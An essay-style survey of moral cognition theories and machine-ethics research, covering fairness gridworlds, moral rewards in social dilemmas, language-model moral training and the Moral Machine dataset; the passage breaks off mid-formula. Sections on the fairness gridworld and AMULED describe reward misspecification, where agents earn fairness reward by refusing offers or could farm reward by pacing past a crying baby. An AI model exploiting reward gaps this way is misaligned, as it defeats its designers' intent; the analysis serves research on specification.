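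Haas also wants to explain how moral attitudes develop in childhood and why they keep changing. Learned values are a plausible explanation, because children react to unfairness before they can state a principle of fairness, and new outcomes keep updating old values. On this view, people change their moral attitudes largely indirectly, through new experiences. A man who wants to stop despising his neighbours might do better to have dinner with them than to argue with himself. Another of Haas's aims is to explain disorders that disturb moral cognition in opposite directions.

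This is all plausible, but other theories can explain the same features. Someone who thinks moral judgements come from emotion can attribute dumbfounding to disgust, and May can attribute it to an unconscious inference. A stronger test would measure people's values beforehand and check whether they predict who will be dumbfounded.

Moral valuationism also implies what Haas calls an economic conception of moral cognition, in which moral considerations presumably compete with other attractions and drawbacks. This conception fits the shock experiments better than it fits people's refusal to trade a sacred value for money.

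### Inference and rules

May's main alternative is that people infer their moral judgements. To infer something is to form a belief from other beliefs, and people often do it without noticing. *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May, 2019) gives the example of a film that opens with two unhappy people in separate rooms of their home. Viewers gather that they are a couple who have just had a fight, but don't consciously go through the steps.

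May argues that people form moral judgements in much the same way, by working out how much harm an action caused and how involved the agent was, including whether she acted or let something happen and whether she intended the harm. Some of these distinctions affect judgements only slightly. Researchers had failed to replicate some early findings that people judge harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect. May and a colleague combined more than 100 studies with over 24,000 participants and concluded that the effect is real but small.

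Haas (2019) replied in *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition* that general-purpose valuation can explain the evidence May cites for rule-based inference. Consequences and personal harm do influence people's judgements, but they could do so by changing the value of an option, without any rule. Haas has a point, because we can't tell how a person reached a judgement from the fact that it varies with harm, just as we couldn't tell from choices in the shock experiments.

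*Defending optimistic rationalism* (May, 2019), a reply to Haas and 20 other commentators, elaborates on May's conception of moral reasoning. In a later article on the brain, he argues more directly against relying on valuation alone. People and many other animals assign negative value to wildfires, but a wildfire does nothing wrong. May concludes that value is neither specific to moral judgement nor sufficient for it. A moral judgement also requires something like applying a rule or categorising the action. Ayars's example of Sam, who dislikes a café after a robbery but doesn't think its customers are immoral, supports the same conclusion.

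A case May discusses makes the difficulty clearer. Grace is touring a chemical plant with a friend and puts white powder in the friend's coffee. She believes it is poison, but it is sugar, and the friend is fine. People still condemn Grace because she believed she was poisoning her friend. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the temporoparietal junction, a brain region that helps people work out what others think, participants judged such failed attempts less harshly.

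A valuationist can say that people assign a very low value to attempted poisoning. But someone who sees a woman stirring powder into coffee must first recognise it as attempted poisoning, and that recognition looks like an inference. Haas can accept this, since on the weaker thesis people think as well as evaluate. It does count against the view that valuation alone produces the verdict.

Inference doesn't seem to be enough for moral action, though. May describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who remain intelligent but struggle to decide what to do. After surgery to remove a tumour, Elliot could no longer manage his time and lost his job. Tammy Myers often spends all day on the sofa because even simple decisions are agonising. These patients tend to give normal answers about what a person ought to do in a hypothetical situation. May thinks they know right from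 wrong but lack the gut feelings that would help them combine their values into a decision.

If so, valuation may explain moral choice better than moral judgement. The two aren't fully separate, because patients with this kind of damage are also unusually willing to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge. But a person can know that she should visit her sick uncle and still not visit him.

In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) take a position between May's and Haas's. They argue that making a moral judgement means categorising something as right, wrong or not morally relevant, using the same general ability people use to categorise other things. This explains what is missing from Sam's dislike of the café without assuming that he consults a rule. A low value could be one of the things that lead people to categorise an action as wrong.

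### Whether moral judgement needs emotion

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotions in a way that judgements about mathematics or geography do not. David Hume wrote that someone who examines a vicious action will never find the vice in it until he looks inward and finds a feeling of disapproval. Haas's view is similar in that moral judgement depends largely on a person's own evaluations. But valuation can happen without any feeling, and it applies to non-moral things such as coffee as well as to moral ones such as cruelty, so one can accept Haas's view without being a sentimentalist.

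May has several objections to sentimentalism. In one experiment, people who smelled something foul judged incest more harshly. But when other researchers pooled many such studies, they found that disgust from an unrelated source had a tiny effect on moral judgements or none. Emotions also often come after the judgement. Recordings of brain activity suggest that people judge an action immoral milliseconds before they judge it disgusting. People feel sorry for a student who missed classes because of a car accident, but not for one who left town with friends, so their compassion seems to depend on what they already think of the student.

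In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, the philosopher Kauppinen agrees that researchers have exaggerated how much feelings influence moral judgement, but argues that May's evidence is compatible with many of the key arguments for sentimentalism. For example, a sentimentalist might hold that to think an action wrong is to think that it deserves anger. This view gives no reason to expect a bad smell to change anyone's verdict, since the smell doesn't affect whether anger is deserved.

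Sentimentalists also have an answer to the wildfire example. People resent an arsonist but only regret a wildfire. Resentment is much more specific than negative value, so it could help to make a judgement a moral one. May would reply that people resent the arsonist because they already think he did something wrong. The timing results from the disgust experiments support May, but they concern only one emotion, and nobody has shown that resentment always follows a judgement of wrongdoing.

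Kauppinen complains that May's notion of inference is too broad. If every unconscious step from one mental state to a verdict counts as inference, it isn't surprising that moral judgement is inferential. Haas's notion of valuation is open to the same complaint, because it includes stored values, values worked out on the spot and values of almost anything. Some of the disagreement between May and Haas may arise because each uses a term broad enough to cover much of what the other describes.

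### Agreements that nobody makes

Contractualism began as a theory in moral philosophy that connects right and wrong with what people could agree to. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and several colleagues proposed that people actually reason this way when they decide whether someone may break a rule. In this process, which they called virtual bargaining, a person imagines what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate.

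Suppose a film crew offers a man £1,000 to take down part of a fence that belongs to his neighbour. She is away and he can't reach her. Repairing the fence would cost her £200. There is a rule against damaging other people's fences, but if she were there, they could probably make a deal. Any payment to her of more than £200 and less than £1,000 would leave both of them better off. One standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the payment p that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

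(1000 − p) × (p − 200)

The answer is £600, which leaves each of them £400 better off. If he has good reason to think she would accept this, he might go ahead and pay her when she gets back. If the crew offered only £100, no payment could benefit both of them, and he should leave the fence alone. A man with only a learned aversion to damaging fences would give the same answer in both cases.

The formula treats the fence as worth £200 to her. If her late father built it, she might refuse any sum, and the man would have to know this to bargain properly on her behalf. Virtual bargaining therefore requires people to infer a lot about each other.

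Imagining what people would agree to also takes time. According to resource-rational contractualism, people therefore approximate the ideal agreement by quicker methods, such as following a rule or adding up harms and benefits, and save the imagined bargaining for cases where these work badly. Its proponents call it a "triple theory" because it combines agreements, consequences and rules. These methods all serve to approximate the ideal agreement, whereas in Cushman's account habits and plans compete for control.

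The theory drew 27 commentaries. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the response from its proponents, uses them to revise the theory and clarify its limits. One commentary concerns animals and future generations, who can't take part in any negotiation. People can imagine a representative for a cow, for example, but they first have to decide that the cow's interests deserve one, and the bargaining formula can't determine whether they do.

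Unequal power causes another difficulty. In the Nash formula, people bargain from what they would have without a deal. A worker with no other income may gain from even a terrible wage, so that wage can count as mutually beneficial even though many people would call it exploitation. A contractualist can require the imaginary bargainers to start from a fair position, but then needs some other account of what people consider fair.

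Haidt's story of sibling incest is also a problem for the virtual bargaining account. The brother and sister both agreed and nobody else was affected, so people who reason by virtual bargaining should approve. A contractualist can reply that people apply a rule against incest because it usually prevents harm, without checking whether it does so here. That explains the first reaction but not why people still condemn the siblings after going through the details. A stored value would explain this better.

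### Rival theories or different levels

Some of these accounts answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. For instance, one can say that a pocket calculator adds, describe how it carries digits, or trace its circuits, and these descriptions don't compete with each other.

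Resource-rational contractualism is largely about the problem of finding, without too much effort, arrangements people would accept. Valuation is closer to a procedure for selecting among options, and May's inferences supply descriptions of those options. Someone who hears about Grace could do all three when she infers that Grace tried to poison her friend, recognises that nobody would accept being treated this way, and assigns a very low value to having coffee with Grace. One of the commentaries argues that moral cognition is contractualist but does not simulate bargaining.

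May still disagrees with classical sentimentalists, who think that someone with no access to moral emotions, her own or other people's, could not make genuine moral judgements. May's position also contradicts the view that assigning a low enough value to an action is the same as judging it wrong.

Researchers could test parts of this by changing only the interests of the person affected. Suppose people learn that the neighbour was planning to tear down her fence anyway. If they immediately stop objecting, their objection can't have come only from a stored aversion to damaging fences. Contractualism predicts this change, but so does a broad valuationism that includes values worked out on the spot, provided people care about what the neighbour wants. The result would therefore count against only a narrower valuationism limited to stored values.

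### What a designer would build

May suggests that an android would need goals or desires, because a machine that only reasoned would probably be incapable of full moral judgement. It would not need emotions. Its designers would give it the ability to work out what others think, calculate outcomes and tell whether actions follow or break rules, and would then let it learn among other social creatures.

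May's position is closer to Haas's than their exchange might suggest, and he cites Haas's 2020 work on artificial moral cognition as an example of the learning he has in mind. They differ mostly in what a designer would supply. A designer who thought valuation was enough would concentrate on the rewards and experiences from which the machine learns, while one persuaded by May would also check that it can represent intentions and rules, because a machine that can't distinguish serving sugar from attempting to poison someone has nothing suitable to assign a value to.

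A sentimentalist would expect less from either machine. May compares an emotionless android, as the sentimentalist sees it, to a person blind from birth who says that ripe bananas are yellow. She is right, but only because she relies on what other people see. Such a machine could still be useful, but its designers would have to keep asking people how they react to new situations, since it couldn't find out from its own responses.

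A contractualist would build a machine that estimates what the people affected want and searches for an arrangement they would accept. The machine would use rules for everyday cases and have some way to detect when a rule no longer serves those people. Its designers would have to decide who counts as affected. A purchasing program that bargained only for the shopper and the shoe company might find a price that pleased both but left the factory workers unpaid.

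## Training artificial agents in small moral environments

A designer who thinks moral cognition is largely valuation has to find out which rewards and experiences would teach a machine to value fair dealing. In 2020, Haas proposed doing this in gridworlds, small simulated environments of discrete states in which a learning agent moves, acts and receives reward. Engineers already used gridworlds to check whether learning agents behave safely. Haas imagined a suite of moral gridworlds in which agents would learn to value and respond to moral content, and described one about fairness as an example. Haas explained how designers could train such an agent but did not report training one.

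### The fairness gridworld

Haas based this gridworld's trade-off between profit and fair dealing on the Ultimatum Game, in which a responder can reject the proposer's split and leave both with nothing. The interaction lasts for an indefinite time, so an offer can affect later rounds as well as the current one.

The designer of such an environment has to choose its states, actions and rewards. The states are the situations the agent can tell apart, such as whether the responder accepted the last offer. The actions include the offers the agent can make. Once the agent has learned from its rewards, the designer can compare its offers with people's. An agent that settles on offering 10% hasn't learned to behave like most people.

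Haas grants that although the Ultimatum Game tracks fairness, it does not explain how fairness works. She argues that a benchmark of human behaviour is enough to model fairness, and that building the model may be a way to start explaining it. This is a reasonable research plan, but agents with quite different values can make the same offers in the game.

In this invented example, an agent divides 10 units with a responder and can offer her 0, 2, 4 or 5. She always refuses 0, and accepts 2, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 1. One agent's reward is the money it keeps. Another's is the Fehr–Schmidt utility, with β, the dislike of being ahead, set to 0.6. If this second agent keeps 6 and gives 4, its reward is 6 − 0.6 × 2, or 4.8. A refusal gives either agent 0. The table shows each agent's expected reward when the responder can refuse and when she cannot.

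| Offer | Money only, veto | Money only, no veto | β = 0.6, veto | β = 0.6, no veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.32 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6 | 4.32 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent rewarded only with money offers 4 when the responder can refuse and nothing when she can't. The agent that dislikes being ahead offers 5 in both cases. If the responder accepted 4 only 80% of the time, the money-only agent would expect to earn 4.8 from that offer and would switch to 5. The two agents would then behave identically as long as the responder could refuse.

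A mild dislike of being ahead isn't enough to keep an agent fair. With a β of 0.3, it offers 5 when the responder can veto the offer, but keeps all 10 units when she can't, for a reward of 7. A designer who matched agents only to people's offers in the Ultimatum Game could not distinguish this agent from one with a β of 0.6. Removing the veto would expose the difference. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) develops a related test that increases what an agent must give up to behave morally.

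### One reward or several objectives

A designer can combine money and fairness in a single reward, as the Fehr–Schmidt utility does. Alternatively, in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent learns about each separately and combines them when it acts. Haas suggested that wanting to model a third consideration, such as honesty, might be a reason to use several objectives. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses this framework to handle an agent's individual and ethical objectives.

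In the invented example, an agent with two objectives would learn that offering 4 earns it an average of 5.4 units and an average lead of 1.8 units, while offering 5 earns it 5 units and no lead. Its designer could then calculate that the equal split is better for any β above about 0.22, and could change β without retraining the agent on these offers. An agent that had learned only the combined value, 4.32, would have to learn a new one whenever β changed.

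However, an agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights will still act unfairly or dishonestly if it can make enough money by doing so. Some moral considerations seem to work more like limits. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes a system in which a supervisor program removes the actions that break certain norms before a learning agent chooses among the rest. If no action satisfies all the norms, the supervisor relaxes them. The agent can't take a forbidden action for any amount of money, but somebody still has to write the norms, which is difficult.

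Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, built agents that learn about money and fairness separately. Two agents play the Ultimatum Game many times, one always as proposer and the other always as responder. They divide a sum of 1. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses one of the same amounts as the least it will accept. The state is the pair of choices from the previous round, which gives nine states. Each agent keeps one table of values for money and another for fairness, and usually chooses the action with the highest combined value:

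Q = (1 − ω)Q(money) + ωQ(fairness)

The weight ω (omega) runs from 0, where only money counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. The fairness reward is a fixed amount r if the players end the round with equal payoffs, and 0 otherwise.

With enough weight on fairness, proposers offered half almost every time. Responders behaved less predictably. With r at 0.2, they mostly insisted on 0.5 when ω was 0.2, more often set their minimum at 0.3 when ω was 0.5, and again insisted on 0.5 when ω was 0.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at ω = 0.5 as forgiving and interpret the higher minimum at 0.8 as a renewed commitment to fairness.

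A less flattering explanation is that the responder may become stricter because its designers reward it for leaving both players with nothing. When a responder refuses an offer, both players get 0, and because these payoffs are equal, both receive the fairness reward of 0.2. Even a proposer that has learned to offer half occasionally offers 0.3, because the agents sometimes act at random. If we ignore later rounds, accepting 0.3 is worth (1 − ω) × 0.3 to the responder, and refusing it is worth ω × 0.2. Accepting is therefore worth more when ω is 0.5 (0.15 against 0.10), but refusing is worth more when ω is 0.8 (0.16 against 0.06).

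When only fairness counted, responders chose all three minimums about equally often. A responder whose minimum is 0.8 refuses an equal split, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this refusal still satisfies their definition of fairness.

This is reward misspecification, in which the reward that designers write down differs from what they want and an agent can earn a high reward by exploiting the difference. Here the designers could fix it by giving the fairness reward only when the responder accepts. The mistake is easy to find because three offers and three minimums make only nine combinations to check by hand, but larger environments have far too many for that.

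### Fairness without a fairness reward

Learning agents can also arrive at equal splits when money is their only reward. *Decoding fairness* (2024) reports that agents do this in the Ultimatum Game when they give weight to both past experience and future rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' money-only baseline, both players chose the fair option about 85% of the time.

Refusing a low offer can increase a responder's total reward if it leads to better offers later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a responder that accepts 0.3 in every round earns a discounted total of 3. If it refuses once and then receives 0.5 in every later round, it earns 4.5. Even if it has to refuse four times before the offer rises to 0.5, it earns about 3.3, so refusing is worthwhile if the proposer raises its offer soon enough.

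*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites such results as evidence that fairness can emerge from agents' own incentives, without outside factors. That may be true of these agents, but *Decoding fairness* acknowledges that researchers need experiments with people to test whether reinforcement learning reliably accounts for human behaviour. People also make generous offers in games they play only once, where a refusal can't improve the next offer.

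This fairness depended on what the proposer could observe. In another version with the same offers and payoffs, Zhang and colleagues let the proposer's state include only its own last offer, and not the responder's minimum. When both agents were rewarded only for money, they now settled on the low offer. Equal splits returned once the responder's fairness reward had enough weight, even though the proposer was still rewarded only for money.

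### Practising on a simulated person

An agent may need thousands of rounds to learn what people will accept, and paying people to play them would be slow and expensive. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2022) therefore trains agents against a computer model of a human responder. The model accepts an offer if it estimates that the offer is better than the responder expected. It also assumes that people in a bad mood are more averse to losses and people in a good mood are less averse.

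The proposers were bandit agents, which learn how good each option is without having to track changing states. They could offer any share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each agent counted how often the responder had accepted and refused each offer. Before each round, it randomly drew a plausible acceptance rate for every offer based on these counts, multiplied each rate by the value of what it would keep, and made the offer with the highest result. The rates drawn for rarely made offers varied widely, so they sometimes came out high and the agent tried those offers again.

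After 10,000 rounds with a responder in a neutral mood, the ten agents settled on offering half. After 100,000 rounds with a responder in a bad mood, they settled on 60%, and with one in a good mood, they settled on 40%.

The agents' reward did not depend on what the responder received, so they were learning how little the responder would accept, although Nobandegani and colleagues describe them as learning about fairness. Few people would call it fair to offer someone less because she is cheerful enough to accept it. A simulated responder can teach an agent how people react to unfair treatment, but a designer who wants the agent to be fair regardless of the reaction must give it another reason to be.

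The agent will also learn any mistakes in the model. Tennant and colleagues call this problem misspecification, in which a simulated environment doesn't match the real one and the behaviour learned there fails outside it. If researchers based their responder only on people who reject low offers, for example, the agent would be poorly prepared for a society with different norms, such as the Machiguenga. Designers could still do most of the training in the simulator and then correct the agent with a much smaller number of real games. That seems a sensible use of a cognitive model, provided the real players resemble the people the agent will meet.

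### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Designers can also make a moral principle part of an agent's reward. Tennant and colleagues call this an intrinsic reward because it comes from the agent's own principle rather than the game's payoffs. They describe agents with such rewards playing three social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both may lose if both act selfishly.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating, so agents that learn only from the payoffs often end up defecting. Over many rounds, each would earn more if both cooperated.

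A utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of the two payoffs. An equality agent's reward is 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum. A kindness agent receives a bonus, ξ (xi), whenever it cooperates. The rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma are:

| Agent's reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
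| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | ξ | ξ | 0 | 0 |

A deontological agent has a norm against defecting against someone who has just cooperated. It loses ξ when it breaks the norm and otherwise receives 0. A fifth agent combines equality and kindness using an adjustable weight.

Researchers tested all five agents in the three games. With enough exploration and time, every type could learn to cooperate fully, but the equality agent was the least efficient. The table suggests this is because its reward is 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, so it has no reason to prefer the better outcome. The problem is worse in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the equality agent receives its full reward whether both players volunteer and get 4 each or neither volunteers and they get only 1 each.

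The kindness agent's weakness is that it gets its bonus for cooperating with anybody, including an opponent who always defects and collects 4 while the agent gets 1. The deontological agent is free to stop cooperating with such an opponent, but its reward gives it no reason to start again unless the opponent cooperates. Each of these rewards captures part of what people might mean by acting morally, but an agent can earn any of them in ways most people would object to.

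Tennant and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that the agent's reward leaves out. In these games, researchers can record the players' combined payoff, how equally they share it, and the smaller of the two payoffs. A pair of equality agents that always defected would score perfectly on equality and badly on the other two measures. Such checks catch only the failures someone thought to measure, but they are much better than relying on the agent's reward alone.

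### From small games to language models

Moral rewards are easiest to write when a task has few moral features. In one *AMULED* environment, an agent has to fetch milk as quickly as possible and passes crying and sleeping babies on the way. Designers can add a reward of 1 for passing through a crying baby and a penalty of 1 for passing through a sleeping one. These hand-written numbers worked better than AMULED's own method, which takes moral feedback from language models. But *AMULED* notes that the relative sizes of such rewards are hard to set in more complex tasks. Even simple rewards need care, because if a baby kept crying and earned the agent another point on every visit, the agent might do better by walking back and forth than by fetching the milk.

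A gridworld's designer also decides which features of a situation the agent will notice. Outside the gridworld, the agent would have to recognise, without being told, that a salary negotiation or a shared taxi fare raises a question of fairness. Haas wanted agents to learn to respond to moral contexts as well as moral content, and acknowledged that identifying contexts is difficult for machine ethics.

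An agent that stores the value of each state in a table has no estimate for a state it has never visited. A neural network partly solves this problem by estimating the state's value from similar states. Language models generalize further because they have learned from descriptions of a very wide range of situations, so researchers have begun to train them in the same games.

*MoralReason* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Elizaveta Tennant's team trained a language model with utilitarian and deontological rewards. The model applied what it had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* argues that this is weak evidence of general moral learning because the training and test games were so alike. It also objects that such training targets only the model's final choices, not the reasoning behind them. The first objection is fair, since a model could learn to cooperate whenever it sees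 a table of payoffs without becoming more considerate in ordinary conversation.

In supervised training, a model learns from example choices instead of searching for reward by trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a 2025 paper, used formulas from economics to calculate what a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated one should choose in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these choices. The model can't discover a trick for collecting reward during this training, but it will copy any mistake in the formulas.

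Training can also produce more selective behaviour than a reward for kindness would. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained agents based on a small Qwen model. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. This is close to the conditional cooperation that Tennant and colleagues wrote into their deontological reward. But defecting against a defector also helps an agent avoid losing money, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent is following a norm of conditional cooperation or protecting its earnings.

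A language model may recognise a moral context and still not act on it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several models in repeated games where moral behaviour conflicted with their own gain. Even when the moral context was explicit, the models often failed to behave morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff. They didn't have to infer that context, so the failure came at least partly from how little weight they gave to morality.

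No one has found a fully satisfactory way to write moral rewards for open-ended tasks. Tennant and colleagues point out that their method needs clear numerical payoffs and, for some rewards, a fixed set of actions. A conversation about whether to report a colleague has neither. Small games can still show how a particular reward goes wrong, and a reward that fails with two players and two actions is unlikely to work better in such a conversation.

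### Values in the division of possibilities

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz gives a deeper reason to doubt that rewards can convey everything people value. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, she argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities they consider. In reinforcement learning, this division is the state space, the set of states and actions to which an agent can attach values.

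Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz considers Masha ambivalent, because she has given up her old values in one sense and kept them in another.

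Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When buying windows, he compares single with double glazing and chooses double, because single glazing is slightly worse for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't use it to divide up his options. Caring even more about birds wouldn't help, because he would still be comparing single with double glazing.

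The fairness gridworld has the same limitation. Suppose its states record only past offers and refusals. Many people would think an equal split unfair if the responder had done nearly all the work, but the states don't record who did the work, so the agent will behave as it would if both had done the same amount, whatever its β.

Aronowitz argues that how people divide up experience depends on more than what they currently find rewarding. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Memories also preserve old divisions, and revising them whenever a person's values change would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz concludes that if these divisions influence choices and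 have understandable causes of their own, they are part of what people value and not just a reflection of it.

Evidence supports the claim that language and memory influence how people divide up events. There is weaker evidence that old moral values survive in those divisions, and Aronowitz has found no study that tests this directly. One could also say that Masha has a leftover habit but no leftover value. Aronowitz replies that treating such divisions as values gives people more ways to improve. For example, Zaid doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of planning with birds in mind. Aronowitz thinks this habit gives Zaid some reason to start caring about them. On the simpler view, he has only adopted a way of thinking that doesn't suit his goals.

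Aronowitz accepts that the argument has less force for some artificial agents. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of a hedge maze quickly. She can compare different ways of representing the maze, or state spaces, by how good a plan each allows, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. This robot may need only a map of the paths, while a robot that trims the hedges also needs their heights. Once the designer has fixed the goal, the environment and the penalty, they determine which state space is best, so choosing it adds no further values.

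This reply works for the maze because the designer knows exactly what she wants, but the designer of a fairness gridworld is trying to copy something she can't fully state. If she measures people's β in the Ultimatum Game and gives it to an agent, she copies how strongly people dislike being ahead but not their sense of which situations are alike, which she would also have to learn from people.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's morality ratings of 50 actions described in short texts. In each of 1,000 rounds, a bandit agent chose from ten of these actions and received a reward based on the human rating of its choice. The researchers also gave each agent a fixed set of similarity judgements about the actions, taken from a language model, and compared these with people's own.

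An agent can use similarity to avoid learning every lesson separately. If people penalise a robot for stealing candy, it should expect them to object to other kinds of theft as well. In a simplified case that Wynn and colleagues analyse, an agent has learned the scores of two actions, y1 and y2, and predicts the score of a third:

predicted score = c(y1 + y2) / (v + d)

Here c is the new action's similarity to each of the known ones, d is the similarity between the two known actions, and v is the general variance of the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stealing candy and stealing a book both score −2, v is 1 and d is 0.5. If an agent's c for stealing a bicycle is 0.6, it predicts a score of −1.6. If another agent's c is only 0.1, perhaps because it groups stealing a bicycle with riding one, it predicts about −0.27. Both agents received the same penalties for the known thefts,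 but the second has much less reason to avoid the new one.

The experiments supported this analysis. Agents with more human-like similarity judgements took fewer bad actions while learning and did better on actions they hadn't seen before. The results held for ten kinds of human values, including honesty and fairness. They show that reward alone doesn't determine what an agent learns, but they don't prove Aronowitz's claim that such divisions are values.

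Teaching machines to distinguish between cases as people do would also pass on human blind spots. Aronowitz cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that many white people sustain their ignorance of racial injustice by not attending to it. Part of that inattention may be a failure to distinguish certain possibilities at all. If so, a machine that copied their sense of which cases are alike could inherit the neglect, even if nobody had rewarded it for treating people unjustly.

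## Using collected moral judgements as a specification

Wynn and colleagues rewarded their agents according to people's morality ratings of 50 actions. Other researchers have applied the same idea to millions of judgements. They fit a model that predicts the judgements and use its predictions to guide a machine, so nobody has to define fairness or harm. For example, a hospital could show its staff a few thousand pairs of patients and ask whom to treat first. A scheduling program could then put patients in the order the staff would probably have chosen.

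Designers who do this have to choose the cases, word the question, find people to answer it, combine conflicting answers, and train a system on the result. Mistakes at any step can be hard to notice later. If none of the hospital's pairs includes a patient who has already waited all day, the program learns nothing about waiting, no matter how many people answer.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors decided what a self-driving car should do after its brakes failed. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and software drew nearly all of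 them from about 26 million possibilities.

The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the characters' ages and whether they were crossing the road legally. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated the difference between how often people spared one group and how often they spared the other, averaging over everything else. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. Since the car always spares exactly one group, this means people spared the younger group about three-quarters of the time.

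People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the other six preferences in order of strength. People favoured those who obeyed the law, those of high social status, those of a healthy weight, women, and pedestrians, and they slightly preferred the car to stay on course.

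Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Awad and colleagues found only a weaker age preference in the Eastern cluster, although *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes the preference as reversed in Asian cultures.

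Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more, perhaps because they are used to seeing the rich treated better. A car programmed with the average answer from such a country would therefore give rich pedestrians more protection.

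Awad and colleagues did not want policymakers simply to adopt the results. They point out that a German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. This rule conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data, and they advise governments that follow it to prepare for a backlash when a car first sacrifices children.

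### What the questions leave out

In the Moral Machine, every death is certain, and each scenario specifies who is a child and who is a doctor. A real car would have only probabilities, and might have to choose between a 5% risk of killing one person and a 40% risk of injuring two. The data contain no such case.

People's judgements also depend on the options available. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being. Staying on course was the weakest of the nine preferences in the Moral Machine, where the cars could not brake. People may care a lot about a car behaving predictably but give predictability little weight when every option kills someone.

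The Moral Machine asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" This suits a designer better than a question about blame because it asks about what to do. But the pictures also suggest which factors might be relevant. A user who sees an executive on one side of the road and a homeless person on the other has little besides status on which to base a choice, and may choose by status without thinking that cars should take it into account. *Human decision-making biases* reports that people's answers also changed with the number of passengers and the way they made the decision.

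The respondents had found the website themselves. Awad and colleagues say their sample probably resembles internet users interested in driverless cars and may not match any country's population. Many respondents also didn't answer every dilemma. When *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalysed data from 1.3 million respondents, it kept only those who had answered all 13 dilemmas and had taken part only once, which left 51,122.

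Hasty answers do less damage if their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. Errors that most users share will bias the average however many answers are collected. For example, if most users overlook the traffic signal in the picture, the average will make people seem less concerned about jaywalking than they are.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may also change once self-driving cars have killed people named in the news. A specification based on answers from 2016 would then be out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, partly because different groups' values conflict.

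### Turning answers into a voting rule

Several of the same researchers went on to build a decision system from the data. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by features, such as how many children it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. They then estimated how much weight each person gives to each feature. An outcome's score for that person is:

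score = β1x1 + β2x2 + ... + βnxn

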